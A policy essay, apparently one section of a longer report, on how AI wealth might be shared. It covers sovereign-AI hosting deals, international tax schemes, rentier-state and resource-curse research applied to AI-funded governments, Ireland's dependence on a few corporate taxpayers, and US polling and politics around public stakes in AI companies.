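Other countries own AI shares through funds that serve only some of their people. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan was among the larger investors in Anthropic's September 2025 fundraising, so part of any gain will go to working and retired Canadian teachers. A Canadian who loses an office job to an Anthropic model has no claim on that gain. A national fund could pay everyone, but only if the government wrote that into the fund's purpose and did not use the fund mainly to support domestic projects.

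Foreign shareholders also depend on American law. The Sanders bill would halve every shareholder's percentage of each AI company, so a British stake worth $110 billion would fall to about $55 billion even if the companies kept their full value. Only people in the United States would receive the public payments, which British customers would help fund.

Phenomenal World finds that the Gulf states' decades of investment in American technology transferred little technology to them and did little for their industry at home. That is one reason they now want the data centers on their own territory.

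### Does hosting data centers give a country power?

Companies sell these projects as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country runs on its own infrastructure and data. Nvidia works with more than ten governments on projects it calls sovereign AI, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), and OpenAI is building computing centers in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The paper compares these deals with the twentieth-century concessions that American and British oil companies held in the Middle East.

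The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, used complicated formulas to calculate Iran's royalties. Yew and colleagues argue that the formulas kept negotiations focused on technical questions instead of who should control the oil. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal ownership, but governments that couldn't examine a company's operations still had little real authority. Yew and colleagues see a similar danger in a cloud service that an American company calls European but runs itself. The company can switch the service off, and American law may require it to hand over data.

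The comparison with oil makes countries that host data centers look stronger than they are, because data centers, unlike oil fields, are not tied to one place. Yew and colleagues acknowledge this difference but still think AI companies can take resources such as land, energy and data from host countries while appearing to be only suppliers.

A country has more bargaining power over a company once the company has paid for a data center there and can't move it. A 1 percent yearly tax on a one-gigawatt data center worth $50 billion would raise $500 million at first, or nearly $100 per person in a country with New Zealand's population. But if the center ran constantly, it would use about a fifth as much electricity as New Zealand does. A company that disliked the tax could also put its next servers elsewhere. Many governments offer tax breaks to attract data centers.

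Gulf states have ambitious plans to host AI infrastructure, but this strategy leaves them dependent on the United States and exposed to attack. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, wants 6.6 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2034, which would cost about $330 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt. It also needs American permission to import the chips, and the Commerce Department has so far licensed Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 units. During the recent war, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that hosting another country's infrastructure can make a state a target without giving it control over that infrastructure.

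Hosting is more useful if the government gets something it can keep. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a deal transfers. A government could ask for a fixed share of the computing time, the right to run open-weight models on it, and access to the operating records. Training local engineers also helps, though less if they learn to use only one company's products. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, which adds to the country's skilled workforce while also creating future customers for Nvidia.

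### Countries with neither capital nor a large market

Poor countries can lose income to AI without buying any. The Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centers and other outsourced office work, which employed around 1.8 million people. If an American bank replaces its call center in Manila with an American AI model, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them. It cannot tax the license fee, because the buyer and the seller are both in the United States.

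Taxes on local purchases raise very little where people are poor. Kenya effectively charges foreign digital companies 3 percent of their sales there. If a country of 50 million people spent $2 per person each year on foreign AI, the same tax would raise $3 million, or 6 cents per person. Such a country also could not afford a meaningful stake in the labs, and it would have more to fear from a tariff threat than Britain would.

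Countries have been trying for years to share tax on multinationals more widely. Under a plan called Pillar One, a quarter of a very large company's profit above 10 percent of revenue would become taxable in the countries where its users are. If Nvidia's last annual profit of about $120 billion counted in full, about $25 billion would become taxable in this way, and a 25 percent tax would raise about $6 billion across all those countries. But many users of Nvidia's chips are American cloud companies, and AI labs that make no profit would owe nothing. The UK government says countries have still not reached a final agreement.

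Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, including an agreement on services sold across borders, and aim to finish in 2027. Poor countries have more influence there, but the United States walked out at the start. An agreement could help poor countries tax what their own residents buy, but it would not help the Philippines recover income from the bank.

Poor countries could receive more if AI tax revenue were divided by population. Suppose every country pooled the revenue from a 3 percent tax on AI sales, and OpenAI and Anthropic's annual sales reached $2.79 trillion, as in Peterson's demanding case. The tax would raise about $84 billion a year, or $10 for each person in the world. A poor country of 50 million would receive $510 million a year. If its own customers made 0.05 percent of the purchases, taxing those purchases directly would raise only $42 million.

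Rich countries would have to give up most of what they collected while losing wage taxes themselves. That makes a global levy unlikely, although governments could start by sharing a small part of the revenue. A windfall clause would need no treaty, but it would pay little or nothing at today's profits.

Sharing computing power would be cheaper. At the earlier estimate of $82 a person for occasional use of a good open-weight model, a country could serve 500,000 teachers and nurses for about $41 million a year. A development bank could pay for that without waiting for a new tax. The service would need reliable electricity and internet connections, and about 2.2 billion people are still offline.

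## States that depend on a few large payers

A government that collected a large income from AI would get most of it from a handful of companies. The government might stop listening to its citizens because it no longer needed their work, as the rulers of many oil states have. Or the companies might threaten to withhold the money until the government did what they wanted. Oil has mostly strengthened rulers because an oil field can't leave the country, but an AI company can move abroad, so it may end up stronger than the government that taxes it.

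### How oil money frees a government from its citizens

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource or a few payers rather than from taxing its people's work. The term got its modern meaning from a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who applied it to states that receive large payments from foreigners. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy observed that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, and can more easily bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Hazem Beblawi added in 1987 that only a few people in a rentier state produce the income, while most only distribute or use it. Giacomo Luciani argued that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in government.

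Under Mahdavy's definition, a US government funded mainly by taxes on American AI labs would not be a rentier state, because the revenue would be domestic. The rentier-state argument would still apply, since the government could fund itself without revenue from most of its people.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) describes how oil wealth might hinder democracy. A government with oil money keeps taxes low, so people have less reason to ask how it spends them. It spends some of the oil money on jobs and favors that keep possible opponents content, and it may stop independent groups from forming. If people still demand change, it can afford more police and soldiers. Oil also creates few skilled jobs, so the country may never develop the educated, specialized workforce that has pressed for democracy elsewhere. AI could weaken this pressure more than oil does, because it could replace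 a skilled workforce that already exists.

### Does oil harm democracy?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using an index of democracy from 0 to 10. He compared each country's score with its oil exports five years earlier, allowing for differences in income, religion and previous government. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them first.

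The damage was smaller in richer countries. Ross calculated that if a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, it would lose 0.93 points with an average income of $800, but only 0.16 with an average income of $8,000.

The evidence for the tax step is weaker. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes did become more democratic, but the effect disappeared within two or three years. Accounting for taxes also reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy. Ross also counted taxes on companies together with taxes on people, so we can't tell from his result whether a government that taxes ten AI companies would behave like one that taxes ten million workers.

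Countries with oil may also differ from other countries in ways that no study can measure. One way to address this is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross did this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo took this approach much further in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from 1800 to 2006. They examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. More resource income went with less democracy in only eight of them and with more democracy in 19. There was no clear pattern in the other 26.

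Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They point out that a country's own history doesn't tell us what would have happened without oil. Oil countries became slightly more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so. Countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 countries without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Lall, who corrected for missing data, also found that oil harmed democracy only after the 1970s.

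Andersen and Ross think oil did little harm to democracy until governments nationalized their oil industries and rulers took the money for themselves. Before then, a few foreign companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept much of the profit. One estimate they cite puts the producing governments' share at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. They can't prove that nationalization was the cause, but the timing fits. If they are right, nationalizing AI in a country without strong democratic institutions could likewise free the government from the companies and leave its citizens weaker.

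*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested the theory in reverse by following 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, but after 15 years these had gained about nine points on a 100-point democracy scale relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. The countries still remained much less democratic than those without oil.

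In *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), Ahmadov combined the results of many studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the size of the effect varies by region and institutions. Smith and Waldner think the harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They note that Latin America's oil producers became democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 3 percent of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries since 1984.

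The closest precedent for taxing private AI companies in a rich democracy comes from the United States. Smith and Waldner describe a study by Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe of American states since the late 1920s. States with more oil and coal income had lower taxes, and their governors won elections by wider margins, even though private companies owned the industry. Less competitive elections are harmful, but much less so than dictatorship.

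### Would governments stop investing in people?

Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* applies rentier theory to AI. It builds on an essay by Rudolf Laine, who joined Drago as co-author of a longer version in 2025. Drago argues that governments and companies look after people because people earn them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI did nearly all the work, the first reason would disappear.

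Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, which later raises that person's earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a 30 percent tax rate, the government gets back $240,000. If a machine does the job instead, it gets nothing back from the schooling. A government that cared only about revenue would then spend the money on data centers instead of schools.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond taxes. Governments also need people to serve as soldiers and police, and to write and apply the law. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and officials can decline to enforce an unjust rule. If AI systems took over these jobs, a government could survive with much less cooperation from its people. Laws that AI systems wrote and interpreted could also become so complicated that ordinary people would struggle to use them.

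Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They point out that even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which helped both countries become democracies two generations later.

Most rich countries are still far from depending on AI companies for revenue. Drago reports that corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and 6.5 percent in the United States. That share could grow quickly as taxes on wages shrink, but this is still a forecast.

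Pensioners are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument. The US government spends more than $1.5 trillion a year on Social Security, mostly for retired people who will never bring in much revenue again. But retired people also vote, and about three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over did so in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. If nearly everyone lived on public payments, a party that proposed cutting them would probably lose.

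But pensions also depend on taxes from well over 100 million workers, none of whom can get a law changed by threatening to leave. A basic income paid for by ten AI companies would have no such protection. Today's pensioners live under governments that still need human soldiers and officials. Their experience shows that voters can protect people who don't produce anything, but it doesn't show whether votes would be enough in a state that hardly needed people.

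Existing democracies have mostly coped well with oil. Andersen and Ross cite studies finding that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies. In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti cite others finding that it makes democracies more stable. Taxing AI companies would therefore probably not, by itself, turn the United States into a dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about the other ways governments would stop needing people, and the experience with oil provides no evidence about those.

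Drago's claim that most rentier states leave their people in abject poverty is too strong. Irwin and colleagues make a similar claim about Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but the figures Drago quotes contradict it for Oman. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births. Equatorial Guinea earned about as much resource income per person in recent decades, but its infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

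Each country had a single autocrat for most of that period, so elections can't explain the difference. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago quotes, think rulers provide welfare when they need it to stay in power. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s. This supports Drago's general point about incentives, but it also means a government can have strong reasons to look after people who bring it no revenue. AI would weaken those reasons if it made a rebellion hopeless.

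### Well paid and unheard in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are the nearest thing to a post-work society today. Foreigners make up about nine tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the private-sector work. Citizens pay no income tax on their wages. They receive free health care and education, help with housing and, in many cases, an undemanding government job. Most foreigners have no claim to these benefits.

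When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, including housing, higher benefits and 60,000 security jobs. Bahrain, which has much less oil money, crushed its protests with help from Saudi and Emirati troops. Rulers in the region evidently try to buy consent first, as the theory predicts, but they keep the means to use force.

Citizens have little say in this. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament. Kuwait had one of the region's most powerful parliaments until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Later that year, Qatar abolished elections to its legislative council, three years after first holding them.

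The Gulf's royal families ruled before oil became important, but oil has helped them keep power. Taxation hasn't given citizens much influence so far. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without offering an elected parliament in return. Gulf citizens live far better than the poor in most democracies, but they depend on a ruler who can change what they receive. A basic income could leave people in the same position if their government no longer needed their votes.

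### Ireland's dependence on a few companies

Ireland, a democracy, uses low taxes to attract American technology and drug companies, many of which book a large part of their worldwide profits there. NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026) puts corporation tax receipts at almost €33 billion in 2025. That is nearly a quarter of the €137 billion in total tax receipts reported in The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). Brennan (2026) reported in the Irish Examiner that corporation tax has grown by 500 percent in twenty years and total tax by 171 percent.

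In Ireland, the ten largest payers accounted for 57 percent of corporation tax in 2024, according to the country's tax authority. Turner (2026) reports in *Fiscal warning* that three corporate groups paid 43 percent of the tax in 2025, about €14 billion, or a tenth of all the tax the country collected. The companies' staff and suppliers pay tax too. Multinationals in three sectors now generate almost €3 of every €10 in tax and social insurance, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026).

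Irish officials can't predict corporation tax receipts well. In mid-September 2026, the finance department signaled that receipts would beat its €35.3 billion projection by "a wide margin" (The Irish Times, *Ireland's corporate tax cake gets bigger*, 2026). About two weeks later, it admitted that receipts would rise but miss even recent forecasts (The Irish Times, *Budget day looms amid first hints of uncertainty over corporation tax*, 2026). The prime minister, Micheál Martin, had warned in early September that the money "may not be there forever" (O'Keeffe, 2026).

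Ireland has begun to save some of its corporation tax receipts. Each year it puts 0.8 percent of national output into a fund for future public spending and €2 billion into a second fund for infrastructure and climate projects. Together these contributions equal about a fifth of the receipts. The government expected the two funds to hold about €16 billion by the end of 2025, enough to replace the tax from the three largest payers for a little over a year. It spends most of the remaining receipts, so ordinary public services now depend on a few foreign companies.

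The Apple case suggests how depending on a few large payers can affect a government's behavior. In 2016 the European Commission found that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages. It calculated that Apple had paid as little as €50 in tax per €1 million of European profit in 2014, and ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion, or about €2,700 per resident. Ireland and Apple both appealed, and Ireland fought the order for eight years. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled against them, and Ireland had to accept about €14 billion, including interest.

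The Irish government said it was defending the country's tax system and its reputation with investors. Its legal case was reasonable, since a lower court had agreed with it in 2020. Siding with Apple may also have made financial sense, because corporation tax in 2025 alone brought in about two and a half times the disputed sum. But few governments would fight in court to refuse €13 billion from a company they did not depend on. Apple stayed in Ireland after losing, which suggests it was less likely to leave than Irish governments feared.

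Irish voters can still replace their government, and the multinationals have helped make the country rich. But if an AI company became as important, it could ask for weaker safety rules as well as lower taxes.

### When one of ten payers threatens to leave

Suppose a country of 10 million people has an annual budget of $100 billion. Ordinary taxes raise $60 billion for public services. Ten AI companies pay $4 billion each, and the government shares this $40 billion equally, so everyone receives $4,000 a year. One company then threatens to move its profits abroad unless the government halves its tax.

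| What the government does | Yearly revenue lost | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the tax for that company | $2 billion | $3,800 |
| Refuses, and the company leaves | $4 billion | $3,600 |
| Halves the tax for all ten | $20 billion | $2,000 |

The government should refuse one company's demand for better terms if the other nine would then demand the same, even if it is certain that the first company will leave. Giving in might look sensible if the deal could be kept secret. A law that sets one public rate for every company therefore strengthens the government's position. Irish officials set out Apple's tax treatment in individual rulings, which are much easier to negotiate in private.

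Suppose the company asks ministers to drop a safety rule instead. Dropping it would cost the budget nothing, but if refusing makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss is $400 million a year. Ministers may decide that the rule isn't worth that much, and the public may never hear about the threat. If a thousand companies each paid $40 million, the expected loss from the same threat by one of them would be only $4 million.

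A company's threat to leave is most believable when it can leave easily, so it has less leverage over a tax on local sales than over a tax on profits it can book elsewhere. The United States is also in a stronger position than Ireland because the leading labs have most of their staff in the United States and need the US government's permission to export many advanced chips.

But the company might also threaten to cut off access to its models. If hospitals and tax offices ran on them, losing the service could do more damage than losing $4 billion. A government could make this threat much weaker by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own computers, though the backup might be less capable.

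### Ways to reduce the dependence

A government that had saved $20 billion before the threat could replace the missing $4 billion a year for five years while it found other revenue or let rivals take the company's place. Saving is the easiest remedy for a democracy, provided it starts before voters come to rely on the whole windfall.

In an autocracy, savings that protect the government from a company can also protect the ruler from the public. Andersen and Ross note that most oil-rich states have funds that help keep spending steady when revenue falls. Andersen and colleagues found that after oil production fell, revenue fell too and protests for democracy increased, so a large fund might postpone both.

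Paying citizens directly makes the money harder to divert, because people notice when their checks shrink. Some economists want oil states to pay out all of their oil income, then tax part of it back to fund public services. In the example, a government that wanted $1,000 per person for schools would have to pay each person the full $4,000, then ask voters for a quarter of it back. It would have to justify its spending as if citizens had earned the money, but it would still depend just as much on the ten companies.

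Direct payments have done little to make governments accountable where people had no power to begin with. In 2010 Iran began paying most of its population about $45 a month to make up for higher fuel prices. The amount stayed fixed for years while inflation wiped out most of its value, and the government became no more democratic. If a government mixes the AI money with other revenue, no one can trace a payment to a particular firm, which makes recipients less likely to side with the companies.

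Broad taxes give a state more protection against the departure of a large company. If people in the example spend $200 billion a year, raising a consumption tax by two percentage points would replace the departing company's $4 billion. This works only if the tax office already collects such a tax and people have income besides the AI payments. If nearly all their money came from those payments, a 20 percent tax on purchases would return to the state only $800 of each $4,000 paid out, and that revenue would fall whenever the payments did.

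Capital accounts could solve part of this problem. If each citizen owned shares in companies around the world, the government could tax the income millions of people earned from them, much as it taxes wages now. No single company could threaten most of that revenue. The accounts would have to be much larger than today's, with limits on selling the shares.

A constitution could also limit how much of any one company's tax the government may spend. Suppose Ireland could spend each company's tax only up to 1 percent of total tax receipts and had to save the rest. Its three largest payers could then each contribute about €1.4 billion to the budget, and about €10 billion of their combined tax would go into savings. A company's threat to leave would put much less public spending at risk. The rule would be painful for Ireland now, because it already spends much of that money, but a country whose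 AI revenue is still small could adopt it with almost no cut to its spending.

Politicians in Alaska and Norway lawfully set aside promises that the rules did not fully protect, which suggests that such rules need very precise wording. Kuwait's experience is more worrying, because a ruler who controls the police and army can suspend the constitution itself. Citizens are safer if breaking the rules would require many people to cooperate. A law could therefore require human judges and human control of the police and armed forces, even where machines were cheaper. Governments that feared a rival's automated army would find such a law hard to keep.

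## Who could pass these programs and who could undo them

American voters still have the power to demand such safeguards, and most of them like the idea of owning part of the AI industry. But polls show much less agreement on how to do it. Any program that passed would also have to survive opposition from owners who could gain trillions of dollars from its repeal.

### Support in 2026

In June 2026, 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, according to the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the polling company Verasight. Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on June 18, the day Bernie Sanders introduced his bill, and June 19. Half of them, 849 people, read that "a Senator" wanted AI companies "to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of this group, 21 percent strongly supported the proposal and 48 percent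 somewhat supported it.

The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64 percent were in favor. With samples this small, a five-point gap could be chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a larger drop among Republicans, from 59 to 48 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some Republican support would probably disappear once the plan became known as a Democratic one.

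The question had no "don't know" option and omitted costs, who would run the fund and whether it would pay anyone. Support is much lower in polls about government ownership more generally.

| Question | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (June 2026) | 69% | 32% |
| The federal government owns part of US companies (July 2026) | 19% | 49% |
| The government's stake in Intel (August 2025) | 43% | 38% |

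The July result is from a CNBC poll listed by Opinion Today (2026), in which almost a third of voters were undecided. The Intel result is from Napolitan News Service (2025), which also found that voters wanted the government to sell the shares as quickly as possible, by 43 to 32 percent. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that 62 percent approved when another pollster asked that month about government stakes in security-related companies that had received taxpayers' money. People may well want AI companies to pay the public without wanting the government to own businesses.

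### Many plans and no majority

In a Verasight survey that let 1,000 people choose any number of seven possible responses to AI, no response reached 50 percent. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that 39.9 percent chose a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend, 37.3 percent chose free retraining, and 36.3 percent chose easier access to unemployment benefits. Only 8.7 percent wanted the government to do nothing.

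A much larger survey measured support for 79 policies among 56,000 people, who were first shown short arguments for and against. More people supported than opposed 61 of them, according to CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). Training and other workforce policies did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. CSAIP wants the gains from AI to reach everyone, so it had no obvious reason to understate support for those last three.

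Blue Rose Research, which ran that survey, also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that machines did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the largest group wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the robots and AI systems. But respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, and few liked the idea of being free to pursue their own interests. This is a problem for Weeks and for Srnicek and Williams, who want people to value work less. It also means voters might use their influence to win retraining for jobs that later disappear.

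Trump and Sanders both like the idea of a public stake in AI companies, but Trump has discussed small stakes that companies would give voluntarily, and Sanders wants a compulsory 50% stake. In *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026), PYMNTS expects Republicans to prefer spending the money on income tax cuts, while Sanders wants to spend it on health care, education and housing. According to Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Trump has taken stakes in more than two dozen companies with almost no support from traditional Republicans. His agreement with Sanders therefore doesn't mean that a public stake has majority support in Congress.

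### The votes against data centers

Voters have been much more united against data centers. On November 3, 2026, ten states had a total of 41 local measures on data center construction, and only one town voted in the industry's favor (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several of its towns banned data centers outright (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, according to Mahoney (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

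These votes show that people will organize against AI companies when the harm is local. A ban doesn't give anyone an income, though, and the company can build in the next county. A better sign for redistribution comes from Texas, where James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the projected cost of the exemption at almost $3.3 billion, or a little over $100 for each Texan. Ending a tax break is also much simpler than creating a national fund.

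### Who would fight back

In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's political committee spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and he lost. AI investors have copied the method. Their committee, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million by the start of 2026, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for state races, on top of the roughly $26 million it spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

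In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. The companies are divided over regulation, but they would probably unite against losing half their stock. The three election sums total $210 million, or $1 for every $33,000 that shareholders would lose under the Sanders bill. The companies could spend a hundred times as much, and the total would still be only 0.3 percent of what the bill would take.

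Money does not always decide elections. Brown returned to the Senate in November after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Many other issues affected that race, but the result suggests that a candidate can attack the industry and still win.

Pension funds would be more sympathetic opponents than billionaires. Suppose a teachers' fund with 500,000 members has $100 billion, including $10 billion in AI businesses covered by the Sanders bill. Losing half of that $10 billion would cost the fund $5 billion, or $10,000 per member, enough to pay each member about $400 a year. A member would still gain overall if the public fund paid the promised $1,020, but not if it paid the $266 that the largest companies' present cash could support. Taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall in many public pension plans, so governors might object as strongly as teachers.

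Free-market critics expect public ownership to make companies worse. The Cato Institute cites a survey in which most finance economists thought partial government ownership would hurt a company's ability to compete. Yet shares in Intel and Trilogy Metals rose sharply after the government bought stakes, and Cato suggests investors expected political protection. That could explain why a company might welcome a small public stake and oppose a large one.

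In the Kent Clark Center's survey *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, the Harvard economist John Campbell argues that the United States has plenty of private capital and should use its revenue to pay down debt. This is a strong objection to borrowing money to buy shares, but it matters less for donated shares, since selling OpenAI's proposed gift would repay only about 0.2 percent of the federal debt.

People who want to redistribute AI wealth also disagree about public ownership. Sanders and Schneier think taxes and public models would work better, though they do not oppose public ownership outright. Wilkins and Tucker note that the left-wing economist Robert Reich has likened Trump's stakes to Nazism. Supporters have to agree on a bill to pass it, while owners, who are defending what they already have, only need to block it.

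### Why the timing matters

Governments created many welfare programs when they needed ordinary people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck gave German workers health insurance and pensions partly to draw them away from the socialist party, which he had banned from organizing. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries with mass armies in the First World War raised taxes on the rich far more than countries without them. People who had sent their sons to fight could argue that the wealthy should contribute too.

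Automation could weaken this leverage, but workers who still have it can use it. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers shut ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a 62 percent raise over six years. Their final contract, agreed in January 2025, also limited automation.

But leverage does not guarantee success, as Sweden's closest equivalent to the Sanders bill shows. In 1976 the main union federation backed a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner, under which large companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their yearly profits to union-run funds. If a company's yearly profits were 10 percent of its value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Roughly four in five Swedish workers belonged to a union, so few movements have been better placed to win.

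Business owners campaigned for years against Sweden's proposal for wage-earner funds, and tens of thousands of people marched against it through Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December, creating five funds that bought shares with money from taxes on profits and payrolls. The center-right government elected in 1991 abolished the funds. Individual Swedes had no shares in their own names, so few people visibly lost anything when the funds ended.

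The case against the leverage argument is that voting can replace striking as a source of leverage. Across rich countries, union membership has fallen by about half since 1985, to roughly 15 percent of workers, yet social spending has grown from about 15 percent of output in 1980 to about 21 percent. Aging populations explain much of that growth, but governments kept their welfare states as unions declined.

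Brazil is a better test because many recipients of its main cash program, Bolsa Família, were too poor to have much power at work. President Jair Bolsonaro had criticized the program for years. In 2021 he renamed it, and shortly before the 2022 election he raised the payment to 600 reais a month, about three times the earlier average. So even a hostile government may prefer taking credit for a popular payment to cutting it.

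Voters seem better at protecting payments they already receive than at winning new taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage found that extending the vote did little by itself to raise such taxes. This supports starting a program early, even if it pays little at first. A small payment to almost everyone would give voters something to defend, though it would need a rule that increased it over time.

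Because companies need customers, consumers also have leverage, but only while they have income from somewhere other than those companies. If a company pays $100 in tax and the recipients spend that $100 on its products, the company gets its money back but loses the products, so it would have been better off not paying the tax. Consumer spending therefore can't be the main reason for owners to provide people with an income.

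### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the Accord

The US government can already hurt an AI lab without owning any of it. In 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which keeps its products out of defense work.

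Courts have split over designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

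A lab also has power over the government, since it can refuse to supply a model or set conditions on how the model is used. That power is limited while the government can buy from a rival. For example, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

A public fund would change these disputes. Suppose the supply-chain label reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion. A fund that owned 5 percent of the company would lose $5 billion, which a president might accept. A fund that owned half would lose $50 billion, but a president who controlled the fund would hardly need the label, because directors elected by the fund could drop Anthropic's restrictions and would be unlikely to sue the government that chose them. If the fund owned half of every lab, the president would have the same power over Anthropic's rivals. Sanders's commission is supposed to be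 independent, but that would offer little protection because the president could probably fire its members.

The president can also get voluntary commitments from AI companies without Congress, as he did with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

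A president could arrange gifts of shares in a similar way, and much faster than Congress could pass the Sanders bill. But a company could withdraw from a voluntary agreement before handing over the shares, and a later president could use the fund to reward friendly companies. PYMNTS notes that it is unclear whether earnings from the stakes would go to the Treasury, where Congress decides how to spend them, or to a separate fund. This is another reason for Congress to vote before the government accepts any shares.

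The public doesn't much trust either the government or AI companies. In Verasight's June survey, 49 percent wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and 15 percent wanted the companies to have it. But CBS News found that most Americans doubt government policy will ensure that people use AI appropriately. Voters may therefore want the government to restrain the companies but not want the president to run them.

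### Enclaves run by their owners

Some investors would rather found new communities than win elections. In *The Network State* (2022), Balaji Srinivasan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, proposes that people who share a goal organize online, buy land in many places and eventually seek recognition as a country. Rich owners could do this without persuading a national majority, but they would still need a government's permission to make their own rules.

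Próspera, a private development on the Honduran island of Roatán, is a semi-autonomous zone created under a 2013 law. The company behind it appoints four of the nine council members, and decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the elected members can't overrule the company. Honduras repealed the law in 2022. The company responded by claiming almost $11 billion, roughly a third of the country's yearly output, under a trade treaty. In 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that such zones were unconstitutional.

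SpaceX used an ordinary election in May 2025 to create the city of Starbase near its Texas launch site. Residents approved it 212 to 6, and most of the eligible voters worked for the company or had relatives who did. Residents can elect their city government, but those who work for SpaceX have no vote on the managers who decide whether they keep their jobs.

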